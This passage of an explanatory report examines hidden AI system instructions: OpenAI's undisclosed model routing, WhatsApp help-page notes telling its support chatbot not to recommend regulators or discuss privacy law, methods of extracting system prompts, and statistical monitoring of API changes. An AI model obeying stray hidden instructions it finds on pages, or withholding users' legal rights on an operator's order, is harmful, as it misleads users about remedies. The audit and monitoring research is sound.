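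OpenAI has a mixed record of announcing changes to its system instructions. Ten days after the promise, it disclosed a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions about image generation. In January 2026 it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" intended to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but it did not publish the new wording.

OpenAI announced some other changes only after they had reached users. On June 6, 2025, it said it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, and the model release notes have no entry for the deployment. On January 10, 2026, the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two settings and accidentally lowered a third, called Extended, which users chose when they wanted more thorough answers. It disclosed all three reductions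 25 days later, on February 4, when it restored the Extended setting. Nothing suggests that it was hiding the accident, which it may not have noticed sooner. But the other two reductions were deliberate, and OpenAI had said it would communicate subtle changes of that kind.

The promise about limitations was the first to lapse. Two entries in the model release notes for June 2025, one on voice and one on o3-pro, have a section on limitations. No later entry, up to August 2026, has one.

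### Sensitive chats sent to another model

The most serious test of the disclosure promise came in September 2025, when some users found that a model other than the one they had selected was answering their emotional messages. This is called *routing*. Software examines each message and decides which model will receive it, without editing a prompt or retraining a model, so the user's choice in the menu no longer determines which model answers.

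OpenAI had given some notice on September 2, when it said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It gave signs of acute distress as an example and said reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The aim was easy to defend after ChatGPT had encouraged people in crisis that spring.

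OpenAI did not say when the switching began. The Decoder reported that users received no notification when it happened. Paying customers complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that was "basically UI theater", as one put it in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In a September 28 post reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing the system, which could switch models for a single message on "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

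That last assurance helps only people who already suspect a switch. OpenAI's release notes for September 25 and 29 covered other features. The notes first mentioned the safety routing on October 3, in an entry about improving GPT-5 Instant's answers to people in distress.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and the technical data that ChatGPT's servers sent with them. For some replies, the data named the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not announced. This evidence from users is stronger than a chatbot's own answer about which model it is, because the label comes from the software that handled the message.

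Lex is less convincing about what caused the switch. In the most telling comparison, the request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while a similar request that began "That's amazing, Nexus", using the user's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model. It is hard to see distress in the second message, but the affection, the name or something earlier in the conversation could have caused the switch. Lex concludes that the system policed emotional attachment in general. That is a lot to infer from one user's chats, which were partly classified by another language model.

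Lex also accuses OpenAI of having promised to intervene only in cases of acute distress. That accusation is too strong, because the September 2 post gave acute distress only as an example. But a reader would hardly have guessed from the post that a compliment might trigger a switch to another model, and "gpt-5-chat-safety" was not one of the reasoning models it named. In his statement, Turley quietly broadened the description of the triggers to emotional topics and that of the models to "a reasoning model or GPT-5".

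OpenAI documented the retrained model more thoroughly than the router. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the October 3 update and that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. Lex had asked the company to publish which categories of message make the router switch models. The October 3 note again gave only one example, acute distress.

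## WhatsApp's hidden notes to its support chatbot, October 2026

In early October 2026, the code of the public help pages of WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, contained notes to its support chatbot. Anyone who opened the code could read them without having to question the chatbot. One note told the chatbot not to recommend a data protection regulator to people who had lost access to their accounts. Another told it not to discuss privacy law with anyone who mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp confirmed that the notes were instructions for the chatbot, but it is not known whether the chatbot followed them.

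### Text that browsers did not display

Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the hidden text was near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" (LLM stands for large language model). WhatsApp's servers sent the text with the page, but browsers did not display it.

The element's name suggests how the text got onto the page. The support chatbot probably retrieves the same help articles that people read. An editor could add guidance for the chatbot to an article and mark it as being for the model only. The software that builds the public page should then leave out the marked block, and if it failed to, the page would contain exactly what turned up in October. Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, also blames a templating error. WhatsApp mentioned only a bug.

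Redact, a company that makes data-deletion software, noticed the first notes on October 8. Its founder, Saltman, reports that the company then read and saved all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre. It found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them, about 15%. Redact also checked 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram, which run on the same system, and found no such notes.

Most of the blocks were harmless. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026), they clarified words that people confuse, directed questions to the right page or described paid plans. One told the chatbot never to suggest that a user enter a false age. Notes like these make a support chatbot better, and WhatsApp could have published them without embarrassment.

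### Lost phones and lawyers

A user can delete a WhatsApp account only inside the app, on their main phone, with a working number. According to the visible help page, if someone has lost the phone or the number, WhatsApp will still remove the account 30 days after deactivation or, generally, after 120 days without use (365 in the US). The hidden note repeated these periods and added the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The note also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete an account manually and from recommending a different phone with an active number.

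Those last two orders may only have stopped the chatbot from giving bad advice. If support staff can't delete an account by hand, a chatbot that offers this is making a false promise. WhatsApp also has good reason not to delete accounts for people who can't show that the number is theirs. The order about regulators is harder to defend this way, because the advice it ruled out is correct, at least for Europeans.

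Saltman writes that a locked-out person got one answer, to wait up to a year. The year applies only in the US, and a European would wait about four months for the account to be deleted. WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe (WhatsApp, 2026) gives the company up to 90 days from the start of deletion to delete or de-identify a user's information, so someone in Dublin who lost their phone and never deactivated the account could wait about seven months for that to finish.

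A related note on the page about deactivating accounts described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost their number. The capitals suggest that the chatbot had been giving other answers and somebody wanted it to stop. The order about regulators may likewise have been added because the chatbot kept sending people with lost phones to the authorities, but this is a guess.

The second sensitive note was on the page about reporting and blocking. Once a user mentioned legal action, lawsuits, lawyers or courts, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms of service, its privacy policy or any other legal document, or to comment on the company's liability. It was also not to "reference, cite, or interpret" privacy laws, "including when a user raises them directly". The note's examples were the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its counterparts in Brazil and California.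 The note ended by referring users to "a qualified legal professional".

Suppose a user writes, "My lawyer says the GDPR lets me have my data erased. How do I ask for that?" Under this note, the chatbot could not mention the GDPR or quote the part of the privacy policy that explains how to exercise that right. It could recommend a lawyer, but this user already has one. WhatsApp's note applied even to users who knew the law and brought it up, while the invented airline's chatbot could discuss compensation with a passenger who asked for it by name.

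The note about lost phones only barred the chatbot from recommending a regulator, and gave no instructions for answering a user who asked whether one existed.

### The published policy

WhatsApp's European users have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission, WhatsApp's lead regulator under the GDPR, or to any other competent authority. The same privacy policy, which took effect on July 2, 2026, lists this right and the right to erasure in one section. But that section is deep in a very long document, and a person with a lost phone is more likely to ask the support chatbot than to read that far.

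Cornelißen points out that the GDPR gives people the right to erasure and the right to complain whether or not a chatbot mentions them, so the notes did not take any rights away. As with the invented airline, the people most likely to be harmed were those who had never heard of these rights.

WhatsApp had already been fined €225 million under the GDPR over what it told Europeans about their data. After the fine, which it called "disproportionate", it rewrote its European privacy policy in 2021, according to Bateman (2021), in *WhatsApp rewrites its Europe privacy policy*. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp refines privacy to comply with Irish watchdog’s order* quotes the company as saying it had reorganised the policy and added detail "as ordered by the Irish Data Protection Commission". The commission could judge the policy by reading it, but without the bug, it would have had to know that the chatbot's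 notes existed before it could ask for them.

### Archived code as evidence

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves dated copies of web pages, has October 9 and October 18 copies of the page about deleting an account. The note about regulators is in the code of the first copy but not the second. Saltman links to both copies, and Cornelißen describes the same difference.

The Internet Archive's copy is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's account of its own instructions, such as the "verbatim" prompt that Grok produced in May 2025. The copy records what WhatsApp's server sent on a known date, ten days before the story broke. Anyone can open it and search for the sentence, without relying on Redact, WhatsApp or a language model.

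Redact's checks found both sensitive notes still on the pages at 21:40 UTC on October 15, and all 102 blocks gone from all 80 pages by 02:08 UTC on October 18. The Internet Archive saved its second copy about half an hour later. Cornelißen reports that the blocks disappeared after the magazine WIRED asked WhatsApp about them.

WIRED published its story on October 19, the same day as Redact. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on another outlet's summary of that story, says that WIRED's journalists examined the code of archived pages from October 9 themselves and confirmed the instructions. This account is indirect, but it is consistent with WhatsApp's reply. Spokesperson Joshua Breckman explained the notes and, in the remarks other outlets carried, did not dispute their wording.

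Redact makes software that deletes people's old posts, messages and data in bulk, so it benefits commercially from stories about how hard it is to leave a platform. This calls for caution about its interpretation, such as of the year-long wait, but it can't have affected the Internet Archive's copy. Saltman also says that most of the blocks were harmless, which a company trying to inflate its discovery might have left out.

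Some coverage claimed more than the code shows. InternetUA says in its headline that WhatsApp deliberately blocked AI advice about protecting users, but the code shows only that WhatsApp had written an instruction to withhold such advice. Showing that the chatbot withheld it would require the chatbot's conversations.

### Is naming a regulator legal advice?

Breckman told WIRED that the support chatbots should help people with WhatsApp itself and leave legal advice alone, as Cornelißen reports.

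That explains much of the note about lawyers. A chatbot that argues about liability with an angry customer may get the law wrong or commit the company to a position it doesn't hold. Cornelißen cites a judgment against Google by a regional court in Aachen as showing that a chatbot's answer legally counts as its operator's own statement, so the risk is real. A human support agent would probably also stop at the word "lawsuit" and suggest a lawyer. Even so, the ban went further than the reason given for it. Interpreting the GDPR for a particular customer is legal advice, but the note also forbade telling the customer that WhatsApp's policy has a section on GDPR rights, which is not legal advice.

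The explanation hardly accounts for the note about regulators. A lost phone or number triggered that note, even if the user had not mentioned the law. Cornelißen argues that naming a competent authority is not legal advice, and WhatsApp names one in its own policy. Saying that the Irish commission accepts complaints requires no opinion on whether a complaint would succeed.

WhatsApp could have argued more convincingly that recommending a regulator goes further than mentioning one, and that a chatbot that recommended a formal complaint for every lost phone would waste the time of users and officials. The chatbot could also easily name the wrong authority, because the right one depends on where the user lives. But these are only reasons to word the answer carefully. Cornelißen suggests giving the chatbot a fixed reply, agreed with lawyers, for questions about access, deletion and complaints.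 The note about lawyers at least sent people elsewhere for help. The note about regulators did not even direct them to WhatsApp's data protection officer, whose contact details WhatsApp links to in the policy.

The bug explains only how the public came to see the notes. WhatsApp said it had fixed the bug, but that doesn't mean it withdrew the instructions, and the chatbot may still be receiving them from a version of the help articles that outsiders can't open. By contrast, when xAI removed Grok's line about Musk and Trump in February 2025, a co-founder said the company had reverted the instruction itself.

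### What the code leaves open

The notes were on the pages by October 8 and remained until at least October 15, though they may be much older. Earlier archived copies could show when the bug put the text in the public code, but not when the chatbot began receiving the instruction, which could have been months before the leak.

It is also not known whether the chatbot followed the instructions. The Hacker News notes that Redact read the instructions, not the chatbot's answers. Redact had at least a week in which it could have repeatedly asked the chatbot about a lost phone and counted how often it named a regulator. A count of zero would not have proved that the instructions worked, because the chatbot might never have named regulators anyway, but a few answers that named one would have shown that the instructions did not work reliably.

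The number of people the note about lawyers could have affected depends on how the chatbot received it. If software fetches only the help pages that match a user's question, the chatbot would have received the note only with the page about reporting and blocking. A customer threatening to sue over a refund might then have had an ordinary conversation about the law. If WhatsApp gives the chatbot all the notes at once, the note's ban applied to everyone who mentioned a court.

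The notes may also have reached other AI systems. Cornelißen reports that Redact found WhatsApp's server sent them to Google's and Bing's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. An AI search tool that used those copies could have received an order meant for WhatsApp's own chatbot. One of the 102 blocks named the support chatbot, which backs up WhatsApp's account of whom the notes were for. The order about regulators didn't name a particular chatbot, so it had no obvious sign that it wasn't meant for another company's model. It is unknown whether any model acted on it.

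It is also unknown who wrote the notes. WhatsApp accepted them as its own instructions, but Breckman is not reported to have said who wrote or approved them. The 102 blocks share a format across 80 pages, so they look like routine work by the people who maintain the help centre, not a lone unauthorised edit like the one xAI described in 2025. The note about lawyers, which lists opinions, defences and liability, reads as if a lawyer had drafted or checked it. The one about lost phones reads more like a quick fix by support staff. Style is poor evidence of authorship, but if these guesses are right, different people may have approved the two notes for different reasons.

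The Irish Data Protection Commission could demand answers to all of this. Cornelißen and InternetUA mention no reaction from any regulator, but they were writing only a day after the disclosure. The commission's older dispute with WhatsApp, which is unrelated to the chatbot, is still going on. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the company could challenge the €225 million fine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *WhatsApp can challenge EDPB decision* (2026).

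An investigator would want the support conversations, which WhatsApp generally keeps for 30 days after dealing with them or 90 days after receiving them, whichever comes first. Conversations from October 15, the last day Redact saw the notes, would therefore be deleted by mid-January 2027, unless a complaint or an investigation gave the company a legal reason to keep them.

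## Whether outsiders can check which instructions are running

Anyone can check WhatsApp's notes in an archived web page, but most hidden instructions never leave the company's servers. For those, outsiders have to rely on text the model repeats, text the company publishes, or changes in the model's answers.

### Text recovered from a model

A model's own description of its instructions is the weakest evidence, since the model can make one up. The description is stronger evidence when it includes a fact that could only have come from the input. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build models into their own software. He had not written a system prompt, yet the model gave the right date. Training can't supply today's date, so OpenAI was almost certainly adding text to the input. When Willison added a system prompt with an instruction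 to speak French, GPT-5 gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

The rest of that hidden text is less certain. Another user, Tommy Hughes, recovered what appeared to be the wording, including an "oververbosity" setting of 3 out of 10. Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, and it answered "about 3/10". His question didn't include the number, so the answer gives Hughes's text some support, but a model that tends towards short answers might well guess a low number.

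Recovering the same text several times is better evidence than recovering it once. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried a few ways to recover its instructions and got the same result each time. A model can repeat text word for word if it is copying from its input, but if it is inventing a prompt, the wording will usually change somewhat between attempts. OpenAI had also announced that study mode ran on custom system instructions, and its summary of them fitted the recovered text.

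A chatbot that repeats the same text across attempts is unlikely to have invented it, but the text may not come from its own system prompt. Grok 4 Heavy may have found another model's prompt through a web search, and it could have found the same page each time. The text can also come from training. A user named Weiss recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had used the document in training, so the model had absorbed it into its parameters. The document did shape Claude's answers, but it was not a system prompt that staff could edit in minutes.

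Recovered text is also often incomplete. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, labels its text for GPT-5.3 Instant a "complete system message" and its text for Gemini 3 Pro "full system instructions". Collectors cannot confirm that either text is complete, because a missing paragraph leaves no visible gap. Some instructions also enter a conversation late. In April 2026 Willison described a feature that keeps OpenAI's coding tool Codex working until it reaches the user's goal. The feature relied mainly on prompts that the software injected at the end of a turn, so even a perfect copy of the opening instructions would not have included them.

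Instructions can be easier to check when the program runs on the user's own computer. In October 2025 Willison intercepted Claude Code's system prompt, so he did not have to rely on the model to repeat it accurately. But Anthropic's servers could have added more text after the prompt left his computer.

### What a published prompt leaves out

A published prompt is stronger evidence than a leaked one because the company has vouched for it. If the text is false, the company has misled the public, while an outsider who reconstructs a prompt badly has only made a mistake. But the company also chooses what to include, so the published text may leave things out.

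Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison reported this in May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found it still true in 2026. Anthropic also does not publish the versions used with web search on, so a user with search on cannot read the exact prompt in use, though the published one may be very similar. If an outsider recovers a prompt that differs from the published text, both can be accurate, since both may be in use at once.

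The published prompts cover only Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic notes that updates to them do not apply to its API, so outsiders cannot use them to learn what instructions another company, such as the invented airline, gives a chatbot built on Claude.

Late publication is harder to notice. Anthropic began publishing its prompts in late August 2024, and Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first ones were all dated July 12. That six-week delay was harmless because Anthropic was just starting its archive, but six weeks would be far too long during an incident. xAI's South Africa edit lasted for hours, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within a week. A company that publishes its prompt every month or so could add and remove an instruction between two entries, and both entries would still be accurate.

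The dates in a Git repository, the type of record that GitHub hosts, may prove little on their own. Whoever creates the repository can make them up, so they need support from someone else's copy. In 2026 Willison had Claude Code turn Anthropic's page of prompts into a Git repository so that readers could see what changed from one model to the next. He openly explained that he used "fake git commit dates" to put the versions in order.

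Publishing prompts can let readers compare a company's statement with the actual edit. When xAI announced on July 15, 2025 that it had changed Grok 4's prompts, Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines on GitHub. Readers could not make that comparison three days earlier, because the repository had never contained the line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

### Who publishes prompts in late 2026

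The Future of Life Institute defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping a version history, and explaining the main design decisions. In July 2026 none of the nine companies it assessed did all of this, though Anthropic came closest. The institute recorded no system prompt disclosure for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

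The institute still credited xAI with regular releases, but in the same entry it dated the last update to December 2025, seven months earlier. xAI's own page lists the last update in November.

| Company | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for Claude's apps, with dated entries | Versions used with web search on; tool descriptions |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, unchanged since late 2025; the code of Grok Build | Chat prompts written since then |
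| OpenAI | Prompts in the code of Codex; a public rulebook for its models | ChatGPT's system prompts |
| Google | The code of its programming assistant, Gemini CLI | The Gemini chatbot's system prompts |
| Meta | No system prompts for Muse Spark, its main model | Those prompts, and the notes for WhatsApp's support chatbot |

OpenAI, Google and xAI have opened the code of their coding tools but keep their current chat prompts private, so programmers get to read more than the general public does. The companies give up little secrecy this way, because parts of such tools run on the customer's computer, where a programmer could inspect them anyway. Anthropic publishes prompts for its chatbot, but Willison described its coding tool, Claude Code, as closed source in December 2025.

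The institute counted about 28,000 words in OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. Meta promised in April 2026 to publish a specification of how it intends each of its most advanced systems to behave, but the institute had found no detailed one by July. Such documents help outsiders judge whether an answer was what the company wanted, but they don't show what else was in the input. A company could publish a sensible rule about honesty and also run a note like WhatsApp's, which told the chatbot not to mention regulators but did not require it to say anything false.

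### Counting answers

Outsiders can also look for a change in a chatbot's answers without seeing its instructions. Suppose that 1% of its replies to a fixed set of everyday questions normally mention South Africa. If nothing has changed and the replies are independent, the chance that five or more of 50 replies would mention it is about 1 in 6,900. An edit as crude as xAI's in May 2025 would show up in an afternoon of testing.

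Subtle edits take far more work. Suppose a chatbot favours one side in 50% of its answers to a set of political questions, and a new instruction raises this to 55%. A tester might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of catching the shift if it is real. The standard formula for the number of answers needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

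The first bracket comes from the two chosen error rates, the second measures how much answers vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the shift. The tester needs about 1,560 answers from before the edit and the same number from after it. To detect a shift half as large, from 50% to 52.5%, the tester needs about 6,270 answers from before and 6,270 from after.

The main obstacle is getting answers from before the instructions changed, because reporters usually start asking questions after an incident has begun, when it is too late to collect them. Someone who tests every day to be ready will get about 18 false alarms a year at the 5% significance level. Even a real change in the answers may not come from new instructions, since a chatbot that searches the web may mention South Africa more often simply because the country is in the news.

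*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that compares whole answers, so the tester does not have to guess which topic will change. The tester collects many answers to the same questions from two sources and compares them position by position. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the sources are probably running different systems. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and measure the gap each time.

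With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or given a hidden watermark, so it typically missed nearly a quarter of real differences. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity service failed, and one was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed; the paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

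That audit had an unmodified copy of the model for comparison because anyone can download Llama. Nobody outside OpenAI or xAI has such a copy of ChatGPT or Grok, so a tester can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. Gao and colleagues also propose this kind of comparison.

### Hourly monitoring

Repeating such a test every hour gets expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, put the yearly cost for one service at $146 with the method of Gao and colleagues and $0.14 with their own. Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to several possible tokens, which carry much more information than the token itself. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory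 tests it could detect a single step of extra training.

The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters anyone can download. One was among xAI's 14 services and none were among OpenAI's 19. The researchers counted only very large jumps, so OpenAI's services may have changed in smaller ways. Only the providers could confirm the suspected changes. When the researchers wrote to several of them about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

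Most services do not return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for these services that uses requests for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. With randomness turned down as far as possible, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these requests it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. If the tie is exact, three replies to a request start with the same token by chance a quarter of the time, so the chance of this happening on all of five such requests is (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000.

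The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different one.

Both monitoring papers cite Grok's altered prompts in 2025 as motivation, but their methods might not have caught those changes. The controlled experiments altered the models' parameters, never a system prompt. A new instruction placed before the "x" would probably shift the probabilities, so detection is plausible, but neither study tested it. The February rule about Musk was in the prompt that handled search results, and the letter "x" gives a model no reason to search. The 2026 study also sampled once a day and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would not have counted the July fault, which lasted 16 hours.

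A larger problem is that these monitors test APIs, while Grok's incidents happened in a bot on X and the sycophancy complaints came from people using ChatGPT. Those products have their own prompts, so even hourly tests of the API could miss a change to those prompts. Companies can also block the tests, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. This blocked the one-token test there, but the limit did not apply on OpenAI's own API.

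A tester who already has a leaked prompt can test whether the app is using it. The tester gives the prompt to the same model through the API, collects answers, and compares them with the app's answers using a test like that of Gao and colleagues. A clear difference suggests that the app isn't using the leaked prompt, but doesn't prove it, because the API may add hidden text of its own. GPT-5's API did this, and xAI's published files include prefixes that the company inserts for API users.

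A match is even weaker evidence. If the leaked text lacks a line about Musk, the two sets of answers can still agree on every question that doesn't concern him. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to well-known models, similarly cautions that passing the same test does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the answers checked. The test did flag one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini.

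### A public log of fingerprints

A company could commit to a prompt without immediately publishing it by using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to write a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

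Each time the company deployed a prompt, it would add its fingerprint and the time to a public log. Other organisations would keep copies of the log so that the company could not delete or backdate an entry. If a dispute arose, the company would release the prompt, perhaps only to a court or an auditor. Whoever received it could compute its fingerprint and check it against the log.

In May 2025, such a log could have shown a new entry at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on the day Grok began talking about South Africa. xAI could still have withheld the wording, but it could not later have passed off a milder version as the original. Journalists would also have had a record of the edit time made that morning, instead of having to rely on the company's statement.

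Someone who has most of a leaked prompt could try thousands of guesses at the missing line until the fingerprint matched the one in the log, so the company should add a long random string to the text before hashing it and release that string with the prompt. Because prompts also contain details that change, such as the date or the user's name, the log would have to record the fixed template, with a separate entry for every version in use.

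A matching fingerprint proves that the company had committed to a certain text by a certain time, but not that the chatbot was running it. A log of approved prompt files would have missed the retired lines in Grok's input in July 2025. To catch such lines, software would have to compute the fingerprint from all the hidden text as it entered the model and attach it to the reply. If that fingerprint matched nothing in the log, the user would have good evidence of an unlogged instruction.

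The company's own software would still issue the receipt, and could issue a false one. An independent auditor with access to the live system could check the receipt. Secure hardware could sign a statement of which program it was running, although users would then have to trust the hardware's maker. Cryptographers have also devised ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such scheme takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and that another needs much less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. Without any of these checks, a log would mostly help a careful company catch its own mistakes and defend itself against false accusations, and would be less useful against a company that lied deliberately.

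### Reasons for secrecy

The security argument against publishing prompts is that they can help people misuse the chatbot. If a prompt lists the warning signs that should make the model refuse, a user can avoid showing them. Tool descriptions also show attackers what the model can do if someone plants instructions in a web page it reads.

Keeping a prompt secret only partly prevents users from learning its rules and evading them. Outsiders had leaked or reconstructed most of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied. The users a company worries about are also the most likely to look for these texts, while someone who only wants to know why a chatbot changed the subject is much less likely to find them. Still, a leaked prompt may be old or wrong, and an attacker has to spend time finding out. That is a fair reason to withhold a list of warning signs, but not the whole prompt. Anthropic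 publishes its rule about users with signs of disordered eating, even though a user could read the rule and hide the signs.

Companies also worry about copying. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reported that people often see system prompts as a chatbot's "secret sauce." For example, OpenAI wrote the instructions for its study mode with teachers and scientists, and Willison remarked that it had created an entire feature from a system prompt. A competitor could copy that work in minutes. Keeping the text unpublished did not protect it, since Willison recovered it easily and found that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to be trying to prevent this.

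Private audits may offer a compromise, in which an outside expert reads the prompt and reports on it without releasing it, but companies may want to control the report. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A company can reasonably remove trade secrets from an audit report, but if it can also remove embarrassing findings, the public must again rely on the company's word.

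The risk of misuse or copying doesn't explain why the most troubling lines in these incidents were kept secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that Grok was told to ignore sources critical of Musk, and no rival would want to copy WhatsApp's order about regulators. Companies could publish instructions that concern politics, users' rights or their own interests, and withhold technical details that would help an attacker. The companies would decide which lines were sensitive, so an outsider would need to see the full text at least occasionally to check those decisions.

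A company could also log a fingerprint immediately and release the text a month later. That would suit a feature like study mode, where the company wants a head start over competitors. But it would have done little for someone locked out of WhatsApp, who needed to hear about the regulator that week.

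## Experiments on what a changed instruction does to answers and readers

Anyone with dated copies of a prompt can give each version to a model and compare the answers. New York Times reporters did this in September 2025 with the prompts xAI had published for Grok. Other researchers have written slanted instructions and measured how much the resulting chatbots changed people's opinions and choices. An instruction that changes many answers can still have little effect on people's opinions, partly because people seldom ask about its subject.

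### Grok under its old prompts

The New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's API. They repeated the questions under system prompts xAI had used on different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025, especially on government and the economy.

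One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of May 16, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". Under the July prompt with the "politically incorrect" line, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between the dates of those two prompts, Grok had told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim several studies support, and Musk had promised to fix that answer.

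The prompts moved Grok's answers in different directions. Grok still leaned left on abortion, discrimination and other social questions, and heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that its answers on these issues had moved further left. An update just after the antisemitic posts also shifted the answers well to the left for a few days. This update was probably the removal of the "politically incorrect" line on July 8. If so, it was the closest the test came to an experiment on a single sentence. Grok said on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, under new instructions to distrust the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff".

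Neither account explains how the newspaper decided that one answer was further right than another, or gives the size of the average shift. "More than half" could mean 21 small changes of emphasis or 21 reversals, and the quoted examples are presumably among the most striking. The reporters asked each question repeatedly, so they are less likely to have mistaken chance variation for an effect of the prompt.

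They also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the public bot's instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the public bot's instructions produced much of the slant, although the business version may still have had the short prefixes that xAI adds for API users.

The rerun, like any test through an API, did not reproduce the live bot on X, which also received threads and search results. A rerun of the prompt published on July 8 would also have lacked the retired lines. The bot may have run on differently trained models in May and July.

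Observing the live product has the opposite problem, because it shows what users received but may not reveal the cause. New England Public Media (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his concerns. An edited prompt may not have caused the change, since Grok could have found Musk's complaint through a search.

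Researchers also can't rerun an experiment once the company retires the model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 handled conversations about abortion, collected in February and July 2026. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and the first message that pressed it. Grok 4.3 took one straight away with 34% of strongly liberal users. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and they can no longer query Grok 3 to test it further.

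### Information about the user

A company can put facts about the user into the system prompt, for example from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. *Position is Power* tested whether models treat such facts differently when the company, rather than the user, supplies them. It used 50 demographic descriptions and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024. In one condition, the system prompt described the user, for example as a socialist. In another, the user gave the same description in a message beginning "I am". The models then each wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative the text was.

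When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" and so perpetuate the exploitation of workers. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lacked courage. When users introduced themselves as socialist or nationalist instead, the model gave both nearly the same bland paragraph about people in the middle of the political spectrum.

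The researchers measured bias as the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of a group across all audiences. The average gap was wider under the system prompt in five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. Such classifiers normally give scores between 0 and 1.

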